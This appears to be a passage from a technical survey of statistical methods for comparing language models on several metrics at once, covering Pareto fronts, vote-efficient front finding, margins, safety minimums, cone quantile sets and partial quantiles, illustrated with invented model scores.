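Metrics that partly reflect the same ability are correlated, so a model that is ahead on one tends to be ahead on the others. For example, if scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every two metrics, the difference between two models on each metric can be written as a part specific to that metric minus a part common to all of them. These *d* + 1 parts are independent and have the same spread. The first model scores higher on every metric exactly when the common part is the smallest. Each part is equally likely to be the smallest, so this has probability 1/(*d* + 1). The second model is equally likely to score higher on every metric, so the two models are comparable with probability 2/(*d* + 1).

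If one metric conflicts with the rest, with a correlation of −0.5 to each of them, the first model wins on every metric only when the part specific to the conflicting metric is the smallest and the common part is the second smallest. The chance that a pair of models is comparable then falls to 2/(*d*(*d* + 1)).

| Metrics | Independent | All correlated at 0.5 | One metric in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
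| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| 30 | 0.000000002 | 0.065 | 0.002 |

Correlation slows the growth because each win makes the next one more likely. A model that has beaten another on nine metrics correlated at 0.5 has a 10 in 11 chance of winning on an equally correlated tenth, compared with 1 in 2 if the metrics are independent. If the tenth metric is the conflicting one, the chance is 1 in 11. Nine agreeing metrics and one conflicting metric therefore leave about as few comparable pairs as seven independent metrics.

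When metrics are more strongly correlated, the probability that two models are comparable falls more slowly as metrics are added. *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima* (2020) shows that for a common correlation *ρ* above 0.5, this probability falls roughly as *d*^(1−1/*ρ*), where *d* is the number of metrics. At a correlation of 0.8, tripling the number of metrics lowers it by only about a quarter. When correlations differ from pair to pair, there is usually no exact formula, but *On the Approximability of Boolean Max-$k$-CSP* (2026) proves a lower limit that holds for any pattern of correlations between normal scores. For ten metrics correlated at 0.5, this cautious limit guarantees that at least 2.6% of pairs are comparable, while the true figure is 18%.

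*Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes* (2012) measures how correlation between objectives affects the size of the undominated set, using artificial optimization problems in which the correlation is adjustable. As the number of objectives grew, the undominated share of solutions rose from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 at a correlation of 0.9, and from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 at −0.2. Shang and Kitsuregawa (2013) argue that conflict between attributes is the more likely case in real databases, and call size estimates that assume independence "meaningless" there.

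The Open LLM Leaderboard falls between these cases. If its seven metrics were independent, about 660 models would be undominated. Javaloy and colleagues counted 487, fewer than that but more than the 415 expected from the six performance tests alone if those were independent. The performance tests are presumably positively correlated to some extent, so the emissions metric, on which small and weak models do best, probably keeps many models in the set. Noise adds others, since a model that is slightly worse than another at everything can score higher on one test by luck.

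### Finding the front with fewer votes

On leaderboards built from user votes, such as Arena, scores are estimates, and each vote takes time or money to collect. VB-EGE, a procedure by Shan and colleagues, chooses which votes to collect next. It uses Borda scores. A model's Borda score on a metric is its average probability of beating each of the other models on that metric. If votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, Borda scores rank the models in the same order as their underlying strengths on every metric, so both give the same front.

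The procedure runs in phases:

1. For every model whose status is still open, and for every metric, collect votes against opponents drawn at random from the full list. The required total per model and metric roughly quadruples from one phase to the next.
2. Estimate the Borda scores and give each open model a gap. For a model that looks dominated, take each rival's smallest lead over it on any metric, and use the largest of these leads. For a model that looks undominated, the gap is the smallest separation needed to confirm its own status or to classify another model correctly against it.
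3. If the largest gap is more than four times the margin of error, settle that model as on or off the front and stop collecting votes for it. Recompute the gaps and repeat until none is large enough.
4. Start the next phase, unless only one model is left. That model goes on the front.

In the capability and safety example, E's gap is 30 points because B leads it by 30 on both metrics, while D's gap is only 10. The procedure would therefore tend to drop E early and use its votes on harder cases.

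With the error rate set at 5%, the procedure stops and returns exactly the right front with a probability of at least 95%. This guarantee assumes that votes follow the Bradley–Terry model and that every gap is above zero. The number of votes needed grows with the sum of 1/gap² over the models, so halving a model's gap quadruples its term in the sum. Shan and colleagues also prove that no method with the same guarantee can use far fewer votes in the worst case.

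The test of VB-EGE used a log of 73,135 decisive Arena votes covering 35 models and five kinds of prompt: general, code, math, creative writing and instruction following. Each simulated vote was drawn at random from the log, with repeats allowed. VB-EGE needed 86.8 million draws on average. The same procedure without early removal needed 16.5 times as many, and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to evenly spread votes needed 18.3 times as many. On two smaller arenas, for search and for images, VB-EGE needed 17% and 40% fewer draws than the next best method. Every method found the log's Pareto front in all 100 trials.

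Early removal reduces the number of votes needed when some models are easy to classify. In a simulation where all the dominated models were equally hard to classify, it did not reduce the number, and with only 16 models the Bradley–Terry fit needed half as many votes as VB-EGE.

The front consisted of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o and a preview of Grok 3. The evidence for exactly these three is weaker than a 95% guarantee suggests. The 86.8 million draws are about 1,200 times the number of real votes, so the experiment shows that the method can recover the front implied by the log, but not that the log is large enough to identify the front for Arena's users in general. About 64% of the draws went to separating the last two models, and the smallest gap was under half a percentage point of win rate.

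The result also depends on how ties are handled. The main analysis left out ties and cases where the voter called both answers bad, which together made up 27.5% of the records for these models. Counting each of these as half a win for both models added MiniMax-M1 to the front. Fitting a statistical model of ties instead put MiniMax-M1 on the front in place of ChatGPT-4o.

### Strict and ordinary fronts

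Shan and colleagues drop a model only if a rival beats it on every metric, so their strict front always contains the ordinary one. The two differ only when models tie exactly on some metric.

Ties are rare among win rates but common on safety tests that many models pass completely. If ten models all refuse 100% of dangerous requests, all ten are on the strict front, however badly they do on everything else. The ordinary front keeps only those that none of the others dominates on the remaining metrics, so it is more useful for a saturated test like this.

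The strict definition suits sampling because we can't prove from any finite number of votes that two models are exactly equal. A tie can still reduce a gap to zero, in which case the procedure may never stop.

### Ignoring small differences

When the undominated set is too large to be useful, one remedy is to ignore differences below some margin. With a margin of 5 points, one model dominates another if it is ahead by more than 5 on at least one metric and not behind by more than 5 on any. Later sections cover two other remedies, which are to restrict the weights or to compare whole distributions as the GSD-front does.

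*PerfArena* (2026) applies this idea to code written by language models. It compares 13 models on measures such as running time, energy use and peak memory, and instead of using a fixed margin, it treats any difference that is not statistically significant as a tie. On one of its two sets of tasks, only 5 of the 78 pairs of models differed significantly in peak memory, and GPT-6 Astra used less memory in all five. Those differences alone made it dominate Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. On the other set, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did not differ significantly on any metric, and both were undominated.

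*PerfArena* adds that a dominated model is inferior under any weighting, which is true of exact dominance but not of dominance with ties. With ties, a dominated model can do worse on memory but be slightly faster, by too little for the test to detect. A user who cares only about speed would be better off with that model.

A margin can also make dominance intransitive. Here are three invented models, again with a margin of 5 points:

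| Model | Capability | Safety | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73 | 73 | 64 |
| Q | 67 | 76 | 67 |
| R | 70 | 70 | 70 |

P leads Q by 6 on capability and trails by 3 on the other metrics, so P dominates Q. Likewise, Q dominates R through its lead on safety, and R dominates P through its lead on honesty. Each model is dominated by another, so the undominated set is empty. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) gives the usual proof that a finite group of models always has an undominated member, but that proof assumes there are no such cycles. The running-list shortcut also fails, because it would report only whichever of the three models came last.

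With two metrics and the same margin on both, cycles are impossible, because a win of more than 5 points always outweighs a loss of at most 5. With three or more metrics, an evaluator who uses a margin should compare every pair and check for cycles.

Rounding scores to grades avoids cycles, since dominance between grades is transitive, and it can also shrink the set. The coarsest grading is pass or fail. If half the models pass each metric, Jacobovic and Zuk's formula gives an expected 3.1 undominated models among 20 for three independent metrics and 10.4 for ten, compared with 7.3 and 19.7 for exact scores. In a large pool, rounding can instead enlarge the set. With three metrics, about 270 of 2,148 models would pass all three and tie for first place, whereas exact scores would leave only 35 undominated. Grade boundaries are also arbitrary, since a cut at 80 gives different grades to models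 scoring 79 and 81 but the same grade to models scoring 81 and 99.

### Minimum scores for safety

A minimum score removes models that no reader should choose, whatever their other strengths. In the three-metric example, a minimum safety score of 65 eliminates A and E and leaves B, C and D. If safety above the minimum has no further value, the evaluator can drop it as a metric. B and D dominate C on capability and honesty, so the undominated set shrinks from five models to two.

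The order of these steps matters when safety is not one of the metrics being compared. Suppose the evaluator first finds the front on capability and honesty alone, which is A, D and E, and then applies the safety minimum. Only D remains. B meets the minimum but was excluded because A dominated it, even though A does not meet the minimum. Applying the minimum first would keep B. If safety is also one of the metrics compared, the order makes no difference, because any model that dominates one that meets the minimum must also meet it.

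To set a minimum, evaluators decide what score is acceptable on a metric rather than how much of one metric to trade for another. Their choice can change the result abruptly. Raising the minimum from 65 to 75 removes D and leaves B as the only choice. Sampling error matters most for models that score near the minimum. On a test with 500 independent pass-or-fail questions, a model that scores 65% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a model with a true rate of 67% would miss a 65% minimum roughly one time in six. Evaluators can lower that risk with a longer test, or report models close to the minimum as undecided.

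### Dropping and grouping metrics

Dropping metrics is the most direct remedy, but the result depends on which ones are dropped. With only general prompts, code and math, Gemini 2.5 Pro is alone on Shan and colleagues' strict front. With only code, math and instruction following, all three members of the full front remain. Removing a metric never enlarges the strict front, but it can add a model to the ordinary front, because one model no longer dominates another if they tie on every remaining metric.

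Some metrics are nearly redundant. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) compares small models on accuracy, time per token, memory and energy per token. The same model was best on all three efficiency metrics. The undominated set had only two members when accuracy was measured on a coding test, three on math problems and four on a broad knowledge test. Dropping two of the efficiency metrics would probably have lost little information.

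Grouping averages related metrics and compares the models on the group averages, so it still uses all the data. This fixes the weights within each group but leaves the weights between groups open. As long as every metric has some weight in its group, every model on the new front was also on the old one. Averaging also reduces noise, which helps when ten versions of one test disagree mainly by chance.

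How to group the metrics is still a judgment. The front contains A, B and C if capability is averaged with honesty and safety is kept separate, but A, B, D and E if capability is averaged with safety. The second grouping lets high capability offset poor safety before any reader has chosen a weight, so metrics that conflict for a real reason should stay in separate groups, even if that makes the front larger.

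## Quantile sets built from a range of weights

On capability and safety, the undominated set contains A, B and C but does not distinguish between them. Yet B comes first or second under any weights, while A and C can each come fourth. Quantile sets use this difference. To belong to one, a profile must score at least as well as a given share of the population under every admissible weight vector. Hamel and Kostner introduced them in 2017 for any data in which each observation is a list of numbers and the analyst prefers some lists to others.

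### From weighted scores to a set

Start with a population, here the five models, and a range of admissible weight vectors. For a profile *z* and a weight vector *w*, write *w*·*z* for the weighted score. Find the share of models whose weighted score is no higher than that of *z*. Do this for every admissible weight vector and keep the smallest share:

*F*(*z*) = minimum over admissible *w* of the share of models *x* with *w*·*x* ≤ *w*·*z*

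The function *F* is called the cone distribution function, after the ordering cone that the range of weights determines. Multiplying *F*(*z*) by the number of models gives the cone rank, and higher ranks are better. For any weights in the range, a model with cone rank 4 does at least as well as four models, including itself.

B is never lower than second, so its cone rank is 4. The table gives the ranks of all five models, with and without a limit on the weights.

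| Model | Cone rank, any weights | Capability weights that give this minimum | Cone rank, capability weight 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | below 1/3 | 3 |
| B | 4 | below 1/3 or above 2/3 | 5 |
| C | 2 | above 2/3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | between 1/3 and 2/3 | 2 |
| E | 1 | any | 1 |

When no models tie, a model's cone rank is its worst possible place, counted from the bottom. A's worst place is fourth of five, or second from the bottom.

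The quantile set at level *p* contains every profile *z* with *F*(*z*) ≥ *p*. There is an equivalent description that is easier to draw. For a single weight vector, let *q*(*w*, *p*) be the ordinary *p*-quantile of the models' weighted scores. The profiles that reach it fill half of the graph, on one side of a straight line. The quantile set is the region where all these half-planes overlap (half-spaces, with more than two metrics):

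*Q*(*p*) = all *z* with *w*·*z* ≥ *q*(*w*, *p*) for every admissible *w*

For the median, *p* is 0.5, and half of five models is 2.5, so a profile has to match or beat at least three models under every choice of weights. The third-lowest score is 70 if only safety counts, and also 70 if only capability counts. At equal weights the models score 50, 70, 75, 75 and 80, so the third-lowest is 75. The median set is therefore all profiles that score at least 70 on capability and at least 70 on safety, and whose two scores sum to at least 150. The remaining weight vectors add no restriction.

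B is the only model in this set. A model can have the median score on each metric and still not be in the middle overall. D has both medians, with a profile of (70, 70), but it is outside the set because its scores sum to 140. At equal weights A, B and C all beat it, so D matches or beats only two of the five models, itself and E.

| Level *p* | Quantile set | Models in it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | At least 50 on both metrics | All five |
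| Above 0.2, up to 0.4 | At least as good as some weighted mix of A, C and D | A, B, C, D |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.6 | At least 70 on both, and a sum of at least 150 | B |
| Above 0.6, up to 0.8 | At least 80 on both | B |
| Above 0.8 | At least 90 on both | None |

### Properties

The set is convex because it is an intersection of half-planes, so any average of two profiles in the set is also in it. Improving a profile never removes it from the set. Raising the level can remove profiles but not add any, so the sets are nested. If the other models improve, the set for a given level shrinks or stays the same, so a model can drop out without having changed.

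Stretching or shifting a metric's scale stretches or shifts the set in the same way, provided the evaluator converts the weights to match. No conversion is needed when all non-negative weights are allowed. In that case, multiplying every safety score by ten leaves all the cone ranks unchanged, so they avoid the normalisation problem that affects composite scores. A curved rescaling such as a logarithm can still change the ranks by changing which weighted averages are higher.

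The quantile sets carry the same information as *F*, since *F*(*z*) is the highest level whose set contains *z*. *Lower cone distribution functions and set-valued quantiles form Galois connections* (Ararat and Hamel, 2019) extends this to groups of profiles. A group lies in the set at level *p* exactly when the lowest value of *F* in the group is at least *p*. To check all of a developer's models against a level, it is enough to check the one with the lowest cone rank.

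### Choosing the range of weights

Narrowing the range of weights can raise cone ranks but never lower them, because the minimum is then taken over fewer weight vectors. With a capability weight between 0.4 and 0.6, the ranks of A, B and C each rise by one, while those of D and E don't change.

The median set grows too, and its corners are now at A and C. It also includes a profile with 96 on capability and 56 on safety, which is less safe than A. A panel that agreed on the range 0.4 to 0.6 as a reasonable compromise may not have realised that it was allowing such a profile.

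The range of weights can also come from a panel of judges. Kostner (2018), in *Multi-criteria decision making via multivariate quantiles*, takes a weight vector from each judge and allows those vectors and every compromise between them. In the worked example, three judges weight two criteria 2:1, 1:1 and 1:2, and the five options score (1, 5), (2, 3), (3, 2), (5, 1) and (5, 5). Under each judge's own weights, the option (2, 3) matches or beats at least two options, counting itself. But its cone rank is 1, because every other option beats it when the first criterion gets 60% of the weight, which is a compromise between the first two judges.

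Kostner regards including compromises as a benefit, since the result does not have to follow any single judge. However, an option can then rank lower than any judge would put it. The range also depends only on the judges with the most extreme views, so one eccentric judge can lower many of the ranks, while adding another moderate judge has no effect.

Allowing all weights can miss cases that are extreme on only one measure. Hamel and Kostner (2021), in *Computation of quantile sets for bivariate ordered data*, sort hurricanes into five categories by wind speed and central pressure. When all weights are allowed, a storm must be severe on both measures to reach a high category. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 had very low pressure but only moderate winds, so they suggest a different ordering cone that would catch such storms. Similarly, an evaluator who allowed all weights when using quantile sets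 to flag dangerous models would miss a model that is dangerous in only one of biology and hacking.

### Upper sets and the gap between them

The sets described so far contain the good profiles, but they are called lower quantile sets because they generalise the lower quantile of a list of numbers. The matching upper quantile set contains every profile *z* for which, under every admissible weight vector, the share of models scoring strictly below *z* is at most *p*. Reversing the order and replacing *p* by 1 − *p* turns one definition into the other.

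For the five models, the upper median set contains every profile with at most 70 on both capability and safety, which includes D and E. With a single metric, the lower and upper sets always overlap, and the overlap is the median. Here they don't overlap, because profiles in the upper set have a sum of at most 140 and those in the lower set have a sum of at least 150. The gap exists because some profiles are incomparable. For example, A is too weak on safety to be in the lower set and too strong on capability to be in the upper one.

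The overlap can reappear at particular levels. At exactly 0.4, the two sets share only D's profile. Hamel and Kostner give an example with four equally likely points in which the sets overlap only at levels 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4.

The gap helps sort models. Kostner recommends options that are only in the lower set, advises against those only in the upper set, treats those in both as neutral, and draws no conclusion about those in neither. Hamel and Kostner call the groups at the median level good, bad and "ugly". Ugly models are much better than the rest on some metrics and much worse on others. In the example, B is good, D and E are bad, and A and C are ugly.

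### What the rank hides

This sorting separates A from D, which both have a cone rank of 2. A is undominated and comes first if capability gets more than two-thirds of the weight, while D is dominated by B and never comes first. A low cone rank can therefore mean that a model is unusual or that it is mediocre.

Hamel and Kostner suggest looking at the weights that produce the minimum. Model A ranks low when safety gets most of the weight, which doesn't matter to a user who cares mainly about capability. Model D ranks low when the weights are balanced, and even with the weights that suit it best, it matches or beats only three of the five models.

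The cone rank is more reliable at the top of the ranking. They prove that a model with the highest cone rank is always undominated, though an undominated model need not have the highest cone rank, as A and C show. The model with the highest cone rank may also be one that no weighted average ranks first. Suppose six models score (90, 10), (10, 90), (45, 45), (40, 40), (35, 35) and (30, 30). The third scores 45 under any weights, and one of the first two always scores at least 50, so the third never comes first. But it always beats the last three, so it has cone rank 4, while the first two each have cone rank 1.

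Cone ranks thus favour all-round performance, sometimes heavily. Hamel and Kostner ranked 42 students by average mark and credit points. The student with the best average, 29.5, had a cone rank of 3, while the highest cone rank, 31, went to a student with an average of 28.38. They argue that the usual rule, which ranks by average mark once a student has earned a minimum number of credits, is no more objective, though they don't present the cone ranking as the true one.

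Cone ranks also ignore the size of the gaps between models. Ha and Hamel (2023), in *Set-valued expectiles for ordered data analysis*, replace quantiles with expectiles, which do depend on the gaps. An expectile of a list of numbers is the point *e* at which

*α* × (total distance of the numbers above *e*) = (1 − *α*) × (total distance of the numbers below *e*)

When *α* is one half, *e* is the mean, and a larger *α* gives a larger *e*. Using expectiles in the half-plane formula gives a set of the same general shape. At one half, the set for the five models contains every profile with at least 70 on both metrics. D is in this set because its profile is the exact average of the five, but it is not in the median set.

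### Added models can reverse the ranking

Suppose A's developer enters three slightly weaker versions of A, with scores of (89, 59), (88, 58) and (87, 57). A now does at least as well as five of the eight models under any weights. B's cone rank is still 4, because all four versions of A are ahead of it when only capability counts. A has therefore overtaken B in cone rank, although neither model's scores have changed.

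Hamel and Kostner determine when such reversals can happen. Adding one model either raises another model's cone rank by one or leaves it unchanged, so A needed three new entries to overcome B's lead of two. A model can never fall behind one that it dominates. But someone can reverse the order of any incomparable pair by adding enough models dominated by the lower-ranked one but not by the higher-ranked one.

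They argue that this is informative. A model may have a high cone rank only because the pool contains many weaker relatives of it. They call such a model "common", as opposed to "rare". To check for this, they remove every model that the leader dominates and rank the rest again. In the enlarged pool, A leads and dominates its three weaker versions and E. Its lead depends on these four models, which nobody would choose over it. Without them, B has cone rank 3, and A, C and D each have 1.

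That is a good diagnostic for an analyst who runs it, but on a public leaderboard, developers could still change the order of other models by choosing how many versions to submit. A fixed reference pool would prevent this. The cone distribution function is defined for every profile, including those of models outside the pool, so an evaluator can choose the pool once and score later models against it. The evaluator would eventually have to replace the pool, once most new models were better than everything in it.

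### Tukey depth and joint quantiles

The construction generalises Tukey depth, a measure of how central a point is, which the statistician John Tukey proposed in 1975. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the population in any half-plane with that point on its edge. The half-planes can face any direction, including those that correspond to negative weights, so depth does not indicate whether a point is better or worse than others.

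Of the five models, D has the greatest Tukey depth, with a count of 2, and the other four each have a count of 1. Tukey depth therefore can't distinguish B, the best all-round model, from E, the worst. It would suit an evaluator looking for a typical model or an outlier, but not one looking for a good model.

Another common definition uses the joint distribution function, which is the share of models that a profile matches or beats on every metric. Out of 5 models, the count is 3 for B, 2 each for A, C and D, and 1 for E. B's joint count includes only itself and the models it dominates. Its cone rank is 4 because that also counts one more model for B always beating at least one of A and C. The joint count is never higher than the cone rank.

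The joint median set contains every profile that matches or beats at least three of the models on both metrics. Its boundary is a staircase with corners at (90, 70), (80, 80) and (70, 90). The set is not convex, since it includes the first two corners but not their average, (85, 75).

There are also two ways to count joint quantiles, and they can give different results. D matches or beats 40% of the models on both metrics, which would put it at the 40% mark. But only B beats D on both, so 80% of the models do not, which would put D at the 80% mark. With one metric, the two counts are always equal. Hamel and Kostner say their definition has the advantage of giving the same set whether one counts from below or from above. Belloni and Winkler's partial quantiles instead leave incomparable models out of the count.

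### Value at risk over test items

The population can also be the test items given to one model, which is often the more important one for safety. Hamel and Kostner developed a quantile set for a similar problem in finance. Ordinary value at risk, at a level such as 10%, is the smallest amount of capital that keeps the probability of ending up below zero at or under 10%. Their version covers a portfolio of several assets whose relative prices are uncertain. If *X* is the uncertain future holding, the set-valued value at risk at level *α* contains every combination of assets *z* that is large enough to add to it:

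VaR(*α*) = all *z* for which *w*·(*X* + *z*) < 0 has probability at most *α*, for every admissible *w*

A standard *t* sets a required score on each metric. A model meets it if, under every admissible weighting *w*, at most a share *α* of the items have a weighted score below *w*·*t*. The standards the model meets form the upper quantile set of its item scores. This set is the set-valued value at risk with the signs reversed, which suits evaluation because an evaluator can't add points to a model's answers but can check which standards they meet.

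Here are two invented models on a test that grades every answer for both helpfulness and safety:

| Share of items | G: helpfulness, safety | H: helpfulness, safety |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80, 80 | 80, 80 |
| 10% | 80, 0 | 80, 80 |
| 10% | 0, 80 | 0, 0 |

Both models average 72 on each metric and score zero on each metric for 10% of the items. With *α* at 10%, checking the metrics separately gives both models a standard of 80 on each. The set-valued version gives the same result for H, whose failures on the two metrics fall on the same items. G fails the two metrics on different items, so 20% of its items score only 40 at equal weights. Its set therefore includes only standards whose two parts add up to at most 80, which rules out even a standard of 50 on both metrics.

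The method thus detects that G fails twice as often as either metric alone shows. But it also counts G as meeting a standard of 40 on both metrics, although one answer in five scores zero on one of them. If helpfulness has more weight, only the unhelpful answers fall short, and if safety has more weight, only the unsafe ones do, so the share of answers that fall short is never above 10%. A joint quantile set would require at least 90% of the answers to meet both minimums at once. Under that rule, G meets a standard of (80, 0) or (0, 80), but no standard above zero on both metrics.

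Hamel and Kostner consider a non-convex set very hard to justify, because a mixture of two portfolios that each cover the risk should cover it too. This argument is persuasive for assets that people can trade for one another. It doesn't apply to hard minimums, because standards of (80, 0) and (0, 80) each allow a different group of bad answers, and their average allows both. When each answer has to be both helpful and safe, the joint version is the right one to use.

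Limiting the weights makes the standards more lenient. If helpfulness has to count for at least 40%, an answer that scores 90 on helpfulness and 30 on safety passes a standard of 50 on both, because its weighted score is at least 54 under every allowed weighting. An evaluator who wants to enforce a minimum safety score should therefore keep the weighting that puts all the weight on safety.

Like ordinary value at risk, the set also ignores how bad the worst cases are. H would get the same result if its failures scored 70 instead of zero. The method needs scores on all the metrics for the same items, which a coding benchmark and a set of dangerous requests can't supply because they have no items in common.

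### Computing the sets

With two metrics, a computer can find a quantile set by rotating a line. Hamel and Kostner's algorithm starts at one end of the range of weights and finds the model with the *K*th lowest weighted score, where *K* is *p* times the number of models, rounded up. It then rotates the line by gradually shifting the weights towards the other end. The same model stays in *K*th place until another ties with it. The algorithm then records the weights and continues with the new *K*th model.

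For the median of the five models, *K* is 3 and the run goes as follows:

1. With all the weight on safety, D is third-lowest with 70. This gives the condition that safety is at least 70.
2. At a capability weight of 1/3, A ties with D and takes third place.
3. At 1/2, C ties with A at 75 and takes over.
4. At 2/3, D ties with C and returns to third place.
5. With all the weight on capability, D is still third, which gives the condition that capability is at least 70.

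The algorithm then discards any tie with only *K* models on or below the line, because Hamel and Kostner prove that the half-plane from such a tie is redundant. The ties at 1/3 and 2/3 each have three models on or below the line, so the algorithm discards them. It keeps the tie at 1/2, which has four and gives the condition that the sum is at least 150.

The amount of computation depends on how many pairs of models are incomparable. If one model is strictly better than another on both metrics, the two never tie, so the line never stops for them. In Hamel and Kostner's worst-case example, eight mutually incomparable points require eight turns and produce nine half-planes. A similar algorithm finds a model's cone rank by turning the line around that model and keeping the lowest count.

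With three metrics, the admissible weights fill a triangle, so there is no single direction to turn in. Löhne and Weissing (2023), in *Finite Representation of Quantile Sets for Multivariate Data via Vector Linear Programming*, find an ordinary quantile another way. From *N* scores, they select the (1 − *p*)*N* with the highest total, allowing fractions of a score. For the median of five scores, the selection is the top two and half of the third, and that third score is the median. Finding the best selection is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem.

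Replacing the scores with profiles makes the total a profile too and turns the problem into a vector linear program, which existing software can solve. Its dual, a companion problem in which the weights are among the unknowns, yields a finite list of weight vectors and thresholds that define the quantile set. This works for any number of metrics. The proof requires that *pN* not be a whole number, which is a minor restriction. For five models at level 0.4, where *pN* is 2, an evaluator could enter 0.39 instead and get the same set.

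Löhne and Weissing give no running times, but the size of the search can be bounded. Each rival divides the possible weights into those that favour it over a given model and those that don't. With 19 rivals, these boundaries cut the range of weights into at most 20 pieces for two metrics, 191 for three and 262,144 for ten, so searching every piece is practical for 20 models. For the 2,148 models and seven metrics of the Open LLM Leaderboard, there could be up to about 10^17 pieces for each model. Trying random weights takes much less computation, but it can only overstate a cone rank, because it may miss the weights at which the model does worst.

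### Use on language models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an application of these quantile sets to language model evaluation. The published examples concern students, storms, insurance and currency reserves. Theoretical work has continued. *Set-valued conditional functionals of random sets* (2025) credits Hamel and Kostner with starting this line of research and extends it to populations in which each observation is itself a set.

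The closest work on language models uses quantiles of a single number. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) estimates how a model's benchmark score varies with prompt format, and reports quantiles such as the 5th and 95th percentiles. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) combines several metrics into a portfolio and compares models by the portfolio's quantiles and its tail value at risk, which averages over the worst cases. The tail measure ranked the models more clearly than the quantiles did.

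Cone quantile sets soon become hard to use as the number of metrics grows. When all weights are admissible, a model's cone rank can't be higher than its rank on its worst metric. Adding honesty to the example lowers B's cone rank from 4 to 2 and those of A and C from 2 to 1, while D stays at 2 and E at 1. A falls to 1 even though it isn't last on any metric, because it has the lowest weighted score when safety gets 40% of the weight and honesty gets 60%. The median set then contains none of the five models, while the undominated set contains all of them. The calculation also treats the scores as exact, although other versions allow for uncertainty in the scores and the weights.

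Ha and Hamel, in *Expectile Based Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, describe a similar difficulty for their expectile sets with many correlated metrics. They propose first reducing the metrics to a few underlying factors, but list how to do so as an open problem. Grouping the metrics by hand is a simple substitute. If the evaluator averages honesty with capability and keeps safety separate, B's cone rank returns to 4, A and D have rank 2, and C and E have rank 1.

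## Quantiles that count only comparable models

A model's cone rank can be lowered by other models that are incomparable with it, because some admissible weights put them ahead. Belloni and Winkler leave these incomparable models out of the count and call the result a partial quantile. A second number gives the share of the population that the count covers.

### Two numbers for each model

Two profiles are comparable if one of them is at least as good as the other on every metric. The calculation has two steps:

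1. Find *p*, the share of the population that is comparable with the profile.
2. Within that share, find *τ*, the proportion that the profile equals or beats.

On capability and safety, model D is comparable with three of the five models: B, which dominates it; E, which it dominates; and itself. So *p* is 0.6. D equals or beats two of these three, so *τ*, which excludes A and C, is 2/3.

| Model | Comparable with | *p* | *τ* |
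|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, E | 0.4 | 1 |
| B | B, D, E | 0.6 | 1 |
| C | C, E | 0.4 | 1 |
| D | B, D, E | 0.6 | 2/3 |
| E | All five | 1 | 0.2 |

Every undominated model has a *τ* of 1, so *τ* alone can't separate B from A and C. A high *p* doesn't mean that a model performs well. E has the highest *p* because every other model beats it, and a model that beat all the others would have the same *p*.

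Multiplying the two numbers gives the share of the whole pool that a model equals or beats, which is 0.4 for A, C and D. We can see why they tie from the separate numbers. A and C each beat their only comparable rival, while D has two comparable rivals and loses to one.

With honesty as a third metric, each model is comparable only with itself, so all five have a *p* of 0.2 and a *τ* of 1. E therefore has the same *τ* as B, even though E is worst on both capability and safety. Leaving the model itself out of the count doesn't help, because *τ* becomes zero divided by zero. Since a model can have a *τ* of 1 either because it outperformed a hundred comparable models or because it had no comparable models other than itself, reports should always include *p* with *τ*.

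Like dominance, the calculation uses only the order of the profiles, so it needs neither weights nor a common scale. The order doesn't have to come from scores. Belloni and Winkler apply the method to 1,600 results from a school programme on tobacco, where each result combines a pass or fail on a knowledge test with the teaching the pupil had received. Their policymaker prefers any pass to any fail and, for the same test result, prefers less teaching. The policymaker doesn't rank a classroom course against a television course. The median result was a pass after both courses. An evaluator could likewise order kinds of answer to a dangerous request without scoring them.

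### Surfaces and quantile points

For a level *τ* between 0 and 1, the quantile surface contains every profile that sits at that level among its comparable rivals. If *X* is a random member of the population, the surface is

*S*(*τ*) = all *z* for which, among the *X* comparable with *z*, at least a share *τ* is no better than *z* and at least a share 1 − *τ* is no worse

With one metric, this is the ordinary quantile. A model in the pool counts on both sides because it is neither better nor worse than itself, so it can be on the surface for a range of levels. D is on the surface for levels from 1/3 to 2/3, and A and C are on it for levels from 1/2 upwards. The 50% surface therefore contains A, C and D. In a pool this small, some levels have no profile.

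Belloni and Winkler represent a surface by the profile with the largest *p*, which they call the quantile point. At 50% this point is D, which is comparable with 60% of the pool, while A and C are each comparable with 40%. At 90% the candidates are A, B and C, and B has the largest *p*, at 60%.

The overall comparability of the population is the smallest *p* among the quantile points, over all levels. For the five models it is 0.6, ignoring levels with no profile. If it is close to 1, readers can interpret the quantile points much like ordinary quantiles. If it is close to 0, at least one quantile point represents hardly any of the population.

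The quantile points depend on which models are in the pool. When A's developer adds the three slightly weaker versions of A from the previous section, A's *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.625 and B's falls from 0.6 to 0.375. Both still have a *τ* of 1, but A replaces B as the 90% quantile point. Adding weaker versions of a dominated model can also raise its *τ*. Three weaker versions of D would raise D's *τ* from 2/3 to 5/6, although no number of them could raise it to 1.

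### How precisely the numbers can be estimated

If the pool is a random sample of *n* models from a larger population, the estimate of *τ* has some sampling error. Belloni and Winkler prove that, in large samples, this error is approximately normal with variance

*τ*(1 − *τ*) / (*p* × *n*)

The product *p* × *n* is the expected number of comparable models, so this is the usual formula for a proportion, applied only to the comparable models. With 100 models and a true *τ* of 0.8, the standard error is 4 percentage points if every model is comparable and about 13 points if only a tenth are. If *p* is 1/*n* or less, there is at least about a one-in-three chance that the sample contains no comparable model.

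The formula is misleading for undominated models because their estimated *τ* is 1, which makes the estimated variance zero however few comparable rivals they have. If a model beats all four comparable rivals in a sample, then at 95% confidence, up to 53% of the comparable models in the population could still be better than it.

The random-sample assumption is also doubtful for AI models, since many are versions of one another. It is more plausible when the population is the test items given to one model. The formula treats each profile as exact, although noise in the scores can make a comparable pair incomparable.

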